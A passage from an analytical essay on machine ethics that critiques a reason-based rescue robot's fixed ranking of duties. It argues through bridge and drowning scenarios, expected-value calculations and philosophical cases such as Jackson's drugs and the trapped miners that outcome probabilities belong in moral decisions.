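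The reward formula printed in the thesis is even looser. It gives a point whenever the river becomes empty, and the simulation removes people who drown from the map, so a drowning could earn a point. The program cannot have used this formula in the random tests, because nearly every episode would then have earned a point.

Totals also don't show how good and bad results combine within an episode. One agent might push someone and let the swimmer drown in half of its episodes, and push nobody and save the swimmer in the other half. Another might push someone but save the swimmer in half of its episodes, and push nobody but let the swimmer drown in the rest. Over 1,000 episodes, each would have 500 pushes and 500 rescues, but only the first would ever harm both people in the same episode.

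*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes the general problem. G is an episode's two totals, one for the agent's task and one for its moral violations, and u is a function that turns them into a single score. A designer can score every episode and average the scores, E[u(G)], or average the totals and score the result, u(E[G]). The two can differ only if u is non-linear, for example if two harms in one episode count as more than twice as bad as one. Readers cannot tell from average returns and average violations which of the two an agent is pursuing. The thesis reports only totals for the random tests, so readers cannot tell from them how often both people died.

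### The missing comparison

The random tests did not include a reward-trained agent. Dargasz explains that the algorithm for the ethical weight requires each action to lead to exactly one next state. An extended version would have to estimate the probabilities of several next states, so it would need far more computation and would lose the formal guarantee.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the value of a policy as an expected sum of rewards, which makes sense when results are random, so the difficulty lies more in the calculation than in the basic idea. However, their guarantee would fail in the random dilemma for another reason. No policy gives both people their best chance, because hurrying is best for the swimmer and waiting is best for the person on the bridge.

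Ordinary Q-learning can handle random results, so the experiments could have included a Q-learning agent with a hand-picked weight for comparison. Dargasz recommends comparison with another reward-based method as future work. Even an agent that always waited would have been an informative comparison. The random tests confirm that the reason-based agent ignores the odds, but without a comparison they cannot show whether ignoring them did any harm.

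### When waiting beats hurrying

A short calculation, which is not in Dargasz's thesis, gives an idea of how a waiting agent would have done. Suppose that the swimmer drowns with probability p at each step and that an agent that hurries needs k steps to pull them out. The swimmer then survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If the agent first waits one step for the bridge to clear, the probability is (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹. Waiting therefore lowers the swimmer's chance of survival by

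(1 − p)ᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹ = p(1 − p)ᵏ.

In return, nobody runs the risk of a push. Let q be the chance that hurrying pushes someone off, and let w now stand for how bad a push is compared with a death, so that w = 1 means equally bad. Waiting is better when

wq > p(1 − p)ᵏ.

The distance to the swimmer in the random tests is uncertain. According to the text, only the randomness was new, but the appendix lists a larger map with three bridges. If every rescue had taken the same number of steps, scores of 761 and 413 would correspond to about two and a half steps, so k = 2 is a reasonable choice. The table uses k = 2 and a push chance of 0.5.

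| Chance of drowning per step | Swimmers saved per 1,000 if the agent hurries | Swimmers saved per 1,000 if it waits | Waiting is better if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 810 | 729 | 0.162 |
| 0.11 | 792 | 705 | 0.174 |
| 0.30 | 490 | 343 | 0.294 |
| 0.60 | 160 | 64 | 0.192 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 0.018 |

At a drowning chance of 0.1, hurrying saves 81 more swimmers than waiting but involves about 500 pushes, or roughly six for each extra life saved. At 0.3, it saves 147 more with the same number of pushes, or between three and four for each life. Someone who thinks a push is a fifth as bad as a death should therefore want the agent to wait at 0.1 and hurry at 0.3. The case for hurrying is stronger at 0.3 even though the rescue score there is poor.

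Waiting reduces the swimmer's chance of survival most when the chance of drowning per step, p, is 1/(k + 1), which is one third for k = 2. Above that point, waiting makes less difference. When p is 0.9, the swimmer is almost certain to die whatever the agent does, so hurrying endangers the person on the bridge for very little benefit. Waiting also makes less difference when the swimmer is far away. If p is 0.3 and the swimmer is ten steps away, it lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

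For k = 2, waiting adds at most about 0.148 expected deaths. If the chance of a push is 0.5, anyone who considers a push at least 0.3 times as bad as a death should therefore prefer waiting, whatever the chance of drowning. If the chance of a push is 0.05, the limits in the first and third rows rise to 1.62 and 2.94, so someone who considers a push as bad as a death should want the agent to hurry in those two cases.

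The model also suggests that the rival agent missing from the experiments, if well trained, would have waited in all three random tests, because the first test's scores of −1 for a push and +1 for a rescue make w equal to 1. Dargasz worries that an agent of this kind might change its behaviour when the chance of drowning moves from 0.10 to 0.11. In this model, that happens only if w lies between 0.162 and 0.174.

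A real swimmer tires, so the chance of drowning would change from step to step, but the model keeps it constant. The single number w has to cover injury, fright, whatever makes pushing someone wrong in itself, and the pushed person's own risk of drowning. That risk depends on p, so w should not be fixed.

That last omission is easy to repair roughly. Suppose that the agent pulls the pushed person out first, that this takes one step, and that they drown during it with probability p. The swimmer then loses the very step that hurrying was meant to save. Hurrying helps the swimmer only if there is no push, and it lowers the expected number of deaths only if

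(1 − q)(1 − p)ᵏ > q.

With q = 0.5, waiting one step would have led to fewer expected deaths in each of the three random tests, even if pushing someone is no worse in itself than any other accident. For k = 2, hurrying leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of a push is below about 0.45 when p is 0.1, or below about 0.33 when p is 0.3.

The result depends heavily on the person on the bridge getting out of the way after one step. If that takes two steps, the expected number of deaths at a drowning chance of 0.1 is 0.34 for waiting and 0.28 for hurrying, and hurrying is also slightly better at a chance of 0.3. The right choice can therefore depend on how many steps the person needs, and the agent has no label for that either.

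## Arguments for leaving probabilities out

Dargasz makes most of the arguments for keeping outcome probabilities out of a machine's moral ranking, but also regards the absence of probabilities as a serious limitation of the reason-based agent.

### Moral robustness

A machine is morally robust if its behaviour changes in a morally significant way only when the circumstances do. Dargasz also asks that significant changes in behaviour be proportional to significant changes in the circumstances.

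1. A moral machine should not change its conduct drastically because of a morally insignificant change in its circumstances.
2. A machine that sets its priorities by expected results can do exactly that. It might wait when the swimmer's chance of drowning is 0.10 per step and hurry when it is 0.11.
3. A moral machine should therefore not set its priorities by expected results.

The reason-based agent passes this test because its ranking does not depend on probabilities, whereas a reward-trained agent switches at a threshold that is a by-product of its training. Dargasz adds that adjusting the rewards to set a particular threshold would be extremely difficult.

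However, insignificant changes in probability add up. Eighty steps of 0.01 raise the swimmer's chance of drowning from 0.10 to 0.90. If no single step could justify a change in conduct, the robot would have to act the same way at both ends, even though hurrying helps the swimmer far less when drowning is almost certain anyway. A robot that must either hurry or wait also cannot respond in proportion to a smoothly rising chance, so it has to switch at some point or never switch at all.

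A fixed order also makes the robot's duties change abruptly at the threshold where a label starts to apply. Suppose the label "a person is drowning" counts as true when the estimated chance is at least 0.5. At 0.49, the robot has no duty to rescue and carries on with its delivery, but at 0.51 it has a duty that outranks the safety of whoever is on the bridge.

The abrupt change at the label's cut-off is worse than the one in an agent that maximises expected value. In the example where hurrying saves the swimmer nine times in ten and waiting does so six times in ten, that agent switches from hurrying to waiting when the chance of a push reaches 0.3. At 0.29, hurrying leads to 0.39 expected deaths and waiting to 0.40. At 0.31, hurrying leads to 0.41 and waiting to 0.40. The agent switches only where the two options are almost equally good, so a slightly misplaced switch does little harm. Just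 below the label's cut-off, by contrast, the robot abandons a person with a 49 per cent chance of drowning for the sake of a package.

Dargasz accepts that a morally significant threshold might exist, and objects mainly to thresholds that nobody has chosen deliberately, which is a point about control. Robustness adds predictability, because people near the river can know what a robot with a fixed order will do without knowing any odds. This is an advantage, though it may not reassure someone on the bridge who can predict that the robot will not wait.

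### Overfitting

Dargasz's second argument starts from the reward-trained agent that learned to wait in the first bridge world.

1. An agent that sets its priorities by expected results learns those results from its training world.
2. Some of them are accidents of that world, such as a drowning time of exactly 15 steps.
3. An agent should not rest its moral priorities on accidents.
4. It should therefore not set its priorities by expected results.

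Jahn and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent uses a single policy for both its task and its morals, norms that exist only implicitly in that policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. The reason-based agent avoids this problem in its ranking, which cannot depend on the drowning time because the judge who teaches the ranking does not know that time.

Dargasz mentions the obvious remedy of training the agent in many worlds with different drowning times, but still sees a principled advantage in an agent whose reasoning cannot pick up such details.

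A drawback of varied training is that the designer has to choose the mix of worlds. Suppose that hurrying always saves the swimmer but always pushes someone off, that a push is a fifth as bad as a death, and that a one-step delay is fatal in some of the training worlds. An agent that cannot tell which world it is in will learn to hurry if delay is fatal in more than a fifth of them. By choosing the mix, the designer therefore decides whether the robot pushes people, perhaps without realising it.

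Real statistics are a better answer to the overfitting argument. A lifeguard who considers how long people can stay afloat in cold water is not overfitting, because that is a fact about people. Dargasz nearly grants this when discussing the random tests, saying that if a drowning chance of 0.3 reflected the real world, one could argue that it should influence the ranking. Designers can also give a planning program such figures as separate inputs and correct them when conditions change. The overfitting argument is therefore strongest against agents that learn the odds by trial and error in one simulator.

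A similar objection applies to the reason-based agent. One correction can set its ranking for every situation, so a judge who corrects it beside an icy river also determines what it will do beside a warm one, where swimmers may survive much longer.

### Control and contestability

Dargasz's objection to accidental thresholds belongs to a broader argument about who decides, and who can object.

1. People affected by a machine should be able to find out how it settles conflicts between duties, and to challenge it.
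2. They can do so if the designers have stated an order of priority, but not if the order is buried in a reward function.
3. Designers should therefore state the order and leave expected results out of it.

Research on self-driving cars shows that the worry about reward functions is justified. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) works out how much risk various published reward functions tolerate. The method compares three journeys: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. It then looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

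G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a journey. In an invented example, if staying parked scores 0, success 1 and a crash −9, then p is 0.9. This reward function favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below one in ten.

Nine reward functions came with enough detail for the comparison. Seven of them gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash than to not driving at all. Even the most cautious of the nine would score driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was meant for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, but it is hard to believe that the other designers meant to accept such high crash rates.

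In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask whether earning a positive reward could be a normative reason for an action. One problem is that an action usually has several reasons for and against it, whereas the reward is a single number. They consider this less worrying when results are random, because the same action can then lead to different rewards. Their main objection is that reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, so a reason should be more than a number that can always be added to others. On the bridge, we cannot tell from an expected value of −0.30 whether the danger is mostly to the swimmer or to the person in the robot's way. Knoks and Slavkovik add that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward".

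These arguments count against hiding moral considerations in a sum, but not against using probabilities. "There is an even chance that this person will fall" describes a particular harm to a particular person, so it still shows what kind of moral reason is involved.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to fixed orders. In their example, saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but philosophers generally accept that the relative importance of such considerations can reverse in other situations. They are criticizing Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which ranks all of an agent's values once and for all, but the bridge robot's ranking of rules is just as rigid.

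The best reply to the argument from control is that designers can state a probability rule as openly as any other. "Do not push if the chance of a push is above 0.3" is as easy to read and dispute as "rescue comes first". Dyoub and Lisi (*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, 2025) write ethical risk assessments as fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree. They check the rules with fuzzy Petri nets, a type of diagram for modelling processes, and illustrate the method with a medical case.

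*Decision-makers without Reasons* (Graff, 2026) develops a variant of Horty's logic of reasons that assigns numbers to both facts and rules, so that several reasons can combine. Graff also sketches how a program could learn the numbers for the rules from data. Critics could then see each number, but nobody would have given an argument for it.

Dargasz likewise distinguishes thresholds that designers hide from thresholds that they state. Suppose a rescue counts as good enough if the swimmer's chances stay above some threshold, and waiting keeps them above it. The robot will stand still while the swimmer drowns, yet its record of its reasoning will show a duty to rescue, a duty not to push and no conflict between them. The record is misleading because it omits the threshold. If the threshold is instead a premise of one of the rules, anyone who reads the rules can find it and object.

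People can sometimes infer a hidden priority too, as the calculation for the self-driving cars shows. *Ethics2vec* (2025) proposes that users estimate from an agent's strategy how it weighs one bad outcome against another, such as a late arrival against a danger to life, and compare the result with their own values. But finding a threshold this way does not enable anyone to change it.

Even granting these replies, plain facts are easier to challenge than probabilities. A single witness can refute the claim that a person was in the water. But if the robot estimated the chance of a push at 0.1 and the person fell, the estimate may still have been correct. To show that it was wrong, the victim would need records of many similar collisions, which only the operator is likely to have. People can therefore fully challenge a probability rule only if the operator keeps and discloses these records.

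### The judge's ignorance

Dargasz defends the ranking in the experiments partly by what the judge did not know.

1. The judge did not know the odds on the bridge.
2. A judge cannot sensibly base a ranking on unknown probabilities.
3. The robot's ranking should therefore not depend on them.

The conclusion does not follow, because the robot may know something when it acts that the judge did not know when teaching it. A doctor who writes instructions for the night shift does not know what a patient's blood pressure will be overnight, but can still write instructions that depend on it. Similarly, a judge could teach the robot to wait if the chance of a push turns out to be high.

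Dargasz also suggests that test results may show that a ranking regularly leads to bad consequences, which would give the judge a reason to revise it.

In the remaining cases, neither the judge nor the robot has a usable estimate. Philosophers and decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one common approach replaces the single probability with a set of probabilities, so each option has a range of expected values.

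A range of probabilities is often enough to make the decision. In the example above, waiting leads to 0.4 expected deaths, and hurrying leads to 0.1 plus the chance of a push, so hurrying is better if that chance is below 0.3. If all credible estimates of the chance lie between 0.05 and 0.2, hurrying is better, and if they all lie between 0.4 and 0.9, waiting is better. The choice is unresolved only if the estimates fall on both sides of 0.3.

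Theories differ on what to do then. Some imply that there is no determinate answer. Others permit any option that comes out best on at least one credible estimate. A third group gives a definite answer, such as choosing the option whose worst expected value is least bad. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.6, that rule means waiting, because the expected deaths from hurrying could be as high as 0.7.

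A judge who knew nothing about the odds would not clearly have reason to adopt the experiments' "rescue first" order either. A cautious one might put the no-push rule first, because at worst waiting leads to one death and hurrying to two.

A stronger version of the argument for leaving probabilities out is that a machine with poor probability estimates might choose better by following a simple rule that ignores them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even if expected value determines which action is right, calculating it may not be the best way to decide.

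Suppose a robot must choose between hurrying and waiting on a bridge. Some bridges have high railings, where a collision pushes someone off one time in ten, and others have low railings, where it does so one time in two. Hurrying leads to 0.2 expected deaths on bridges with high railings and 0.6 on those with low railings, while waiting leads to 0.4 on both. If the two kinds are equally common, a robot that ranks its duties in a fixed order averages 0.4 expected deaths, because it either always hurries or always waits. A robot that acts on its own estimate of the danger does better if it is right more than half the time.

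If nine bridges in ten have high railings, however, always hurrying leads to an average of only 0.24 expected deaths. The robot would have to be right more than nine times in ten to do better. Ignorance therefore supports a fixed order when estimates are unreliable and the same answer is nearly always right. Even then, a robot that also knew how common each kind of bridge was would do no worse by using its estimates, since it could disregard them when they were too unreliable to help.

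Other work on moral machines gives rules a similarly limited role. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) offers rules for text-generating programs to use when reliable probability estimates are unavailable. Even these rules depend on a rough grade of uncertainty. The program gives a full answer with a disclaimer when uncertainty is low, a partial answer with a reference to an authority when it is medium, and a direct warning when it is high.

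*Accounting for Context* (2026) also favours rules over utilitarian calculation as uncertainty grows, but cautions that following rules strictly can have undesirable results in novel situations. Good statistics are often unavailable for these situations, so a lack of estimates does not by itself make a fixed rule trustworthy.

Outcome probabilities are also easier to learn in some cases than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that feedback can help to identify good procedures for familiar, short-term effects, but is much harder to obtain for effects in the distant future. The result of a collision on a bridge is clear within seconds, so an operator with many robots could soon have useful figures. The case for ignoring probabilities would weaken as the operator collected more of them.

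### Neutrality between moral theories

The last argument is about what designers are entitled to assume.

1. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, and designers should not build a disputed theory into a machine.
2. Weighing expected results presupposes consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of actions make them right or wrong.
3. Designers should therefore not make machines weigh expected results.

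Dargasz makes the same criticism of purely rule-based machines, which Dargasz thinks presuppose deontology, the family of theories that judge actions by whether they conform to rules or principles. Using reasons seems to avoid this problem, because people who hold different moral theories can accept the same reason. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, one such reason for giving money to Doctors Without Borders is that people are dying. A utilitarian may explain this reason by the bad consequences of not helping, and a Kantian by respect for human dignity. Both can also accept the fact that an action will probably kill someone as a reason against it, so reasons can be neutral between moral theories without leaving out probabilities.

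The claim that weighing expected results presupposes consequentialism is also too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists can derive the expected-utility formula from general conditions about which choices are permissible. One condition is that an impermissible choice stays impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly. Non-consequentialists can accept such conditions, and some consequentialists reject the formula because they want to give more weight to avoiding risk.

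The formula is not perfectly neutral, because it requires agents to choose the best option, which leaves little room for the common idea that some good deeds go beyond duty. But designers can use probabilities without the formula, for instance by limiting the acceptable chance of breaking a duty.

Banning probabilities is also a moral commitment. It implies that when the duty to rescue conflicts with the duty not to push, it makes no difference whether a push is almost certain or very unlikely. Many opponents of consequentialism would reject that.

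Dargasz does not defend a ban on probabilities as a principle. Dargasz thinks the moral judge should decide whether expected consequences count, and must also be free to set no threshold. Under the current design, the judge cannot make this decision because their replies cannot mention probabilities. Neutrality is therefore a better argument for making probabilities optional than for excluding them.

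Leaving the choice to the judge raises the question of who should judge. Dargasz warns that relying on public opinion could commit the machine to ethical relativism, roughly the view that moral truth depends on what a society or group accepts. As partial safeguards, Dargasz suggests consulting ethicists and giving the robot some initial reasons that a wide range of theories support. Few theories treat a remote chance of killing someone like a near certainty, so an accurate list of widely supported reasons would probably have to mention probabilities.

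## Arguments that risk is itself a moral reason

In Frank Jackson's example, a doctor named Jill should prescribe drug A, which relieves her patient's skin complaint without curing it, because drugs B and C each have an even chance of killing him. A variant of the case shows that a remote chance of killing someone differs morally from a large one.

Suppose instead that C is out of stock and B is a cure, but some bottles contain poison by mistake. If half contain poison, B is as bad a choice as before. If only one bottle in a million contains poison, the earlier scores (90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death) give B an expected value of 0.999999 × 100 − 0.000001 × 100 = 99.9998, and Jill should prescribe it.

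A score of −100 is far too mild for a death. With that score, Jill would prescribe B whenever fewer than one bottle in twenty contained poison, which is reckless for a skin complaint. But the point still holds if death scores −1,000,000. B is then worth about 99 when one bottle in a million contains poison and about −500,000 when half of them do.

A theory that ignores probabilities has to treat both versions alike, because in both A will bring relief and B may either cure or kill. If the theory forbids B, it does so even when the chance of death is one in a million, and Jill could prescribe hardly any medicine, since most can kill somebody. If it permits B, Jill may prescribe it even when the chance of death is one in two.

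### The trapped miners

*The miners paradox* reproduces a similar case that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, while blocking the other drowns them all. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

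If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five expected deaths and blocking neither leads to one. The rescuers should therefore leave both shafts open, even though they know that blocking the correct shaft would have the best outcome. If the miners are in A with probability r, blocking A leads to 10(1 − r) expected deaths, so it is better than leaving both open when r is above 0.9.

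The case is also a puzzle about logic. In *The Miner Puzzle*, Pruss (2011) lists five claims that all seem true: the miners are in A or in B; if they are in A, we should block A; if they are in B, we should block B; it is not the case that we should block A; and it is not the case that we should block B. These claims contradict one another if we accept modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Y from X and "if X, then Y". Some philosophers propose giving up that rule.

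A reason-based agent avoids the contradiction, though not very satisfyingly. Suppose it has one default rule for each shaft and knows only that the miners are in one of the two. In Horty's logic, a rule is triggered only if its premise follows from what the agent accepts, and here neither premise does. The agent therefore has no duty and leaves both shafts alone. That happens to be the right choice, but the agent would also do nothing if limiting the loss to one miner required some action, such as opening a sluice.

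The agent does worse if its designer makes it accept the more likely label as true. With a 60 per cent chance that the miners are in A, it would accept "the miners are in A" and block that shaft. That action is the most likely to be the best, but it leads to four expected deaths instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the main lesson of Jackson's case to be that choosing the action most likely to be the best is the wrong policy, since Jill should prescribe the one drug that has no chance of being the best.

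### Rules that use ignorance instead of odds

Designers who want to keep probabilities out can give the machine a rule that applies when a fact is unknown. "If it is not known which drug kills, prescribe neither" gives the right answer for Jill, and a similar rule works for the miners. The premises are plain facts, so the agent can apply the rule without numbers. Weighing the odds can be much harder. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who also uses Jackson's case, argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical gain nothing by turning to expected utility.

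However, when only one bottle in a million contains poison, Jill still does not know whether hers does, so a rule of this kind would forbid B in that case too. Similarly, an agent that insisted on certainty would let one miner drown when the miners were 99 per cent likely to be in A, although blocking A would lead to only 0.1 expected deaths. A designer can relax "known" to allow for a little doubt, but then has to set a threshold for how much.

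Another option is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. This rule also favours drug A and leaving both shafts open. It is reasonable when nobody can estimate the odds and one mistake would be far worse than the other.

The rule fails in the one-in-a-million version because B can still kill. It can also fail in the original case. Suppose drug A causes a fatal allergic reaction in one patient in a hundred million. All three drugs then have the same worst result, so the rule no longer favours A. Someone can restore the sensible answer only by deciding that the allergy is too unlikely to count, which is a judgement about probability.

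### Three senses of "ought"

There is something odd about saying that Jill ought to prescribe A when she knows that another drug would be better. Many philosophers explain this by distinguishing senses of "ought", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three:

- What someone objectively ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not anyone knows them.
- What someone subjectively ought to do depends on their own beliefs, including how confident they are.
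- What someone prospectively ought to do depends on what their evidence supports.

The objective, prospective and subjective oughts can all differ. Suppose that C is in fact the cure, but a mistaken laboratory report gives Jill near-conclusive evidence that B is. She misreads the report and still thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Objectively she ought to prescribe C, prospectively B, and subjectively A.

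Some philosophers think only one of these is the real "ought" and argue about which. Others accept more than one. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar groups beliefs and evidence together under "subjective permissibility" and gives the example of firefighters who burn off dry vegetation to prevent a bushfire. If the wind later changes and carries the fire toward a town, the burn was objectively wrong, but it may still have been subjectively permissible if nobody had reason to expect the change. Lazar points out that we are often as sure of judgements like this as of judgements about cases without uncertainty, and concludes that moral philosophers should not leave risk to technical experts.

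A machine cannot follow the objective "ought", because it would need facts it does not have when it acts. It has only its own estimates, so its decisions can be right only in the subjective sense. The objective standard is still useful in a simulator, where the programmer can work out afterward which action would have been best.

Designers should not be satisfied with the subjective standard, because a robot that had wrongly learned that collisions are harmless would meet it even when it ran into people. The prospective standard is the most useful for design and testing because it also requires the robot's estimates to fit the available evidence.

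Dargasz defends the "rescue first" ranking on the grounds that the judge lacks evidence about the odds. This defence is also prospective, so it no longer holds once the judge has that evidence. Anyone who has seen the results of the random tests has a fair idea of how dangerous a collision is.

### Whether a chance can be a reason

Baum and colleagues give their robot rules that start from morally relevant facts, which does not by itself rule out facts about chance or evidence. "Half of these bottles contain poison" is as much a fact about the present as "a person is in the water", and a chemist could check it. "Jill's evidence does not favour B over C" is also a fact. If such facts can be reasons, a machine that considers the odds is still acting on reasons.

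Someone who accepts only the objective "ought" can reply that the reason against the fatal drug is that it would kill the patient. The even chance reflects Jill's ignorance, and an adviser who knew everything would have no reason to mention it. On this view, Jill is not to blame if she prescribes A, but blame is a separate question from what there is reason to do.

This reply leaves a machine with very little to act on. The machine can apply a rule only if it can recognise the rule's premises, and in Jill's position the only premises it can recognise are about the evidence.

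Some risks may not be due to ignorance. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, observes that even full knowledge would not reveal the result of a truly random process in advance, because nothing has settled it yet. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, raises the related worry that objective consequentialism presupposes facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. He considers this assumption highly dubious and thinks the problem extends to several other moral theories.

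The description of the random bridge world includes everyone's position and a 0.5 chance that a collision pushes someone off, but nothing that determines whether a particular collision will. (A programmer could perhaps predict this from the computer's random number generator, but the generator is not part of that world.) If the robot waits, that world contains no fact about whether a collision would have made the other person fall, so the 0.5 chance is the most informative fact about the danger.

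A more moderate position is that the probability of harm determines how much another reason weighs, but is not itself a reason. The reason not to hurry is that the person on the bridge may die, and this reason is stronger if death is likely. This avoids counting the death and its probability as two reasons. It does not help a designer who wants to leave probabilities out, since a fixed ranking cannot represent a reason whose strength varies with probability.

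According to Lazar, the philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Milne hold that an extra 0.01 of probability should have the same bearing on a decision whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. If that premise is right, Dargasz cannot dismiss the step from 0.10 to 0.11 as morally irrelevant without dismissing every other step of 0.01. Oddie and Milne argue that their premise leads to maximising expected utility, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject the premise.

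Lazar also raises a difficulty for using one set of principles for helping and another for harming. Sometimes we do not know whether an action will help or harm, so it is unclear which set applies. Suppose the robot's arm might either pull a swimmer out or break the swimmer's neck. The robot can hardly decide whether using the arm counts as a rescue without some idea of which outcome is more likely.

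### Risks that come to nothing

The arguments so far treat a chance of death as important because someone may die. Some philosophers go further and hold that exposing a person to a risk can wrong or harm them even if nothing happens. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, they call such exposure pure risk imposition.

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, gives the example of Shooter, who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, Target. She pulls the trigger once, the gun does not fire, and she never does it again. Bowen sets aside any fright Target might feel if she heard about it later. Shooter's act seems seriously wrong even if Target never finds out.

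One explanation is that the risk itself harmed Target. Claire Finkelstein argues that people want not to be at risk, and that frustrating this desire makes their lives go worse. Bowen objects that we usually want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. He compares this with a man who hopes for snow because he wants to ski, and who gets no benefit from the snow if he doesn't go skiing.

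Oberdiek's explanation is based on autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of stepping there safely, even if no one ever steps there. Exposing people to risk likewise narrows the range of acceptable options in their lives. Oberdiek concedes that not every risk does this, since a trap in a remote forest takes no acceptable options from someone who lives and works in a city.

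A reviewer for the law site Jotwell thinks risk "limits" a person's options only metaphorically, because in some cases the victim has as many choices as before. Bowen adds that the explanation does not cover babies, who have no autonomy to lose. It also fits Target badly, since she was asleep and not choosing anything.

Bowen's most general objection concerns adding the harm of a risk to the harm that results. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm. One victim has a 0.5 chance of receiving it and another a 0.25 chance, and the risks themselves harm them by 50 and 25 units respectively. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125. But they have suffered the same shock, and it seems wrong to say that the first is worse off.

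Finkelstein proposes that the injury, if it occurs, absorbs the harm of the risk, so that each victim's total harm is 100 units. Bowen replies that the shock would then make the first victim worse off by only 50 units and the second by 75, and that this is no more plausible.

Bowen concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases. He still thinks that what Shooter did matters morally, and that a person exposed to a greater risk may be wronged more without being harmed more. According to Bowen, Thomson sees the appeal of a right not to be put at risk but does not think we have one.

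If putting someone at risk can wrong them even when the harm does not occur, the scores in the bridge experiments leave out that wrong. They include people who were pushed off the bridge but not people who were hit and kept their balance. An agent trained with the same scores as its reward would also overlook this second group.

The ordinary expected-value calculation has a similar gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for some non-consequentialists, a reckless act that happens to do no harm is still worse than one that was certain to do none. The value of an outcome then depends partly on what else might have happened, which standard expected utility theory does not allow. In the example where hurrying scores −0.30 and waiting −0.40, the robot should wait if exposing someone to a 0.2 chance of a fatal fall is itself a wrong that counts for more than 0.10. The swimmer's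 danger adds no matching wrong to waiting, because the robot did not create it.

A defender of the reason-based design can treat some risks as moral reasons without using probabilities. "Moving forward would endanger this person" states a fact about the present, which may be completely certain. Baum and colleagues' robot, which waits in front of the bridge while anyone is on it, already comes close to obeying a duty not to endanger people.

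But that duty needs some measure of danger, since a ban on every risk would rule out even driving a friend to the airport.

Sven Ove Hansson, who rejects such a ban, proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Contractualists, who look for rules that no one could reasonably reject, have a similar idea but disagree about when to ask for people's agreement. Suppose everyone near the river is equally likely to be the swimmer or the person on the bridge. If the chance of a push is 0.2, each person's chance of dying is 0.15 if the robot always hurries and 0.20 if it always waits, so in advance they should all prefer a robot that hurries. If the chance of a push is 0.5, each person's chance of dying with a robot that hurries rises to 0.30, so they should prefer one that waits.

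Other contractualists ask whether people could reasonably reject the rule once they know how it turned out for them. On this view, a person who drowned after a push has the same complaint whether the chance of drowning was 0.2 or 0.5. This supports a designer who wants to ignore probabilities, but it is hard to reconcile with permitting ordinary driving, which will almost certainly kill a few people so that many others can save a little time.

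### Almost hopeless rescues

A strict priority for rescue applies no matter how small the chance of success is. Suppose that hurrying gives the swimmer a one-in-a-million chance of survival, that waiting gives none, and that hurrying has a 0.9 chance of knocking someone else off a bridge to their death. The robot would still hurry, and in a million such cases it would save about one swimmer and kill about 900,000 other people.

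Nothing in the experiments was this extreme. Dargasz argues that the low rescue score in the deadliest random test does not show worse ethical performance, because the robot still had good reason to attempt the rescue. Dargasz therefore considers a count of successes the wrong measure and suggests an Ethical Turing Test instead, in which people assess the machine's decisions with access to its reasoning.

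This is partly right, because a lifeguard who tries and fails has not acted worse than one who succeeds. But the objection to the hopeless rescue applies however it ends, because it is clear before the robot moves that it will endanger one person for almost no benefit to the other. Human assessors who knew the odds would probably object to the decision itself.

Another answer is that the duty disappears when a rescue is impossible. The rule could begin "if the swimmer can still be saved", which is a factual condition with no number in it. It would stop the robot from endangering anyone for the sake of someone already dead. But a rescue with one chance in a million is still possible. If "can" instead means "has a reasonable chance", the rule contains a probability threshold again.

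Dargasz also considers splitting the duty in two. The robot would have a duty to pull people out before they drown, ranked above the no-push rule, and a duty to pull them out as quickly as possible, ranked below it. A robot with enough time would then wait for the bridge to clear. This would probably have prevented the 44 needless pushes in the first test.

It does not help with hopeless rescues. The duty to save the swimmer before they drown still comes first, and only hurrying gives the robot any chance of fulfilling it. In a river where drowning is random, the robot also can't be sure it has time to wait. In Dargasz's own words, the robot should wait if there is "likely enough time".

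### Rules that permit catastrophe

Dargasz acknowledges that a strict ranking is open to an old criticism of duty-based ethics, that obeying a rule whatever the consequences can lead to disaster. In the standard example, a terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill thousands, and the only way to find it is to torture the terrorist. Someone who follows a strict rule against torture has to let the bomb go off.

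A version of the problem arises in the bridge case, because the label "a person is on the bridge" is true whether there is one person or forty. A robot that ranks rescue first would therefore drive into a crowd to reach a single swimmer. This would happen even if every result were certain, and a label for the number of people could correct it.

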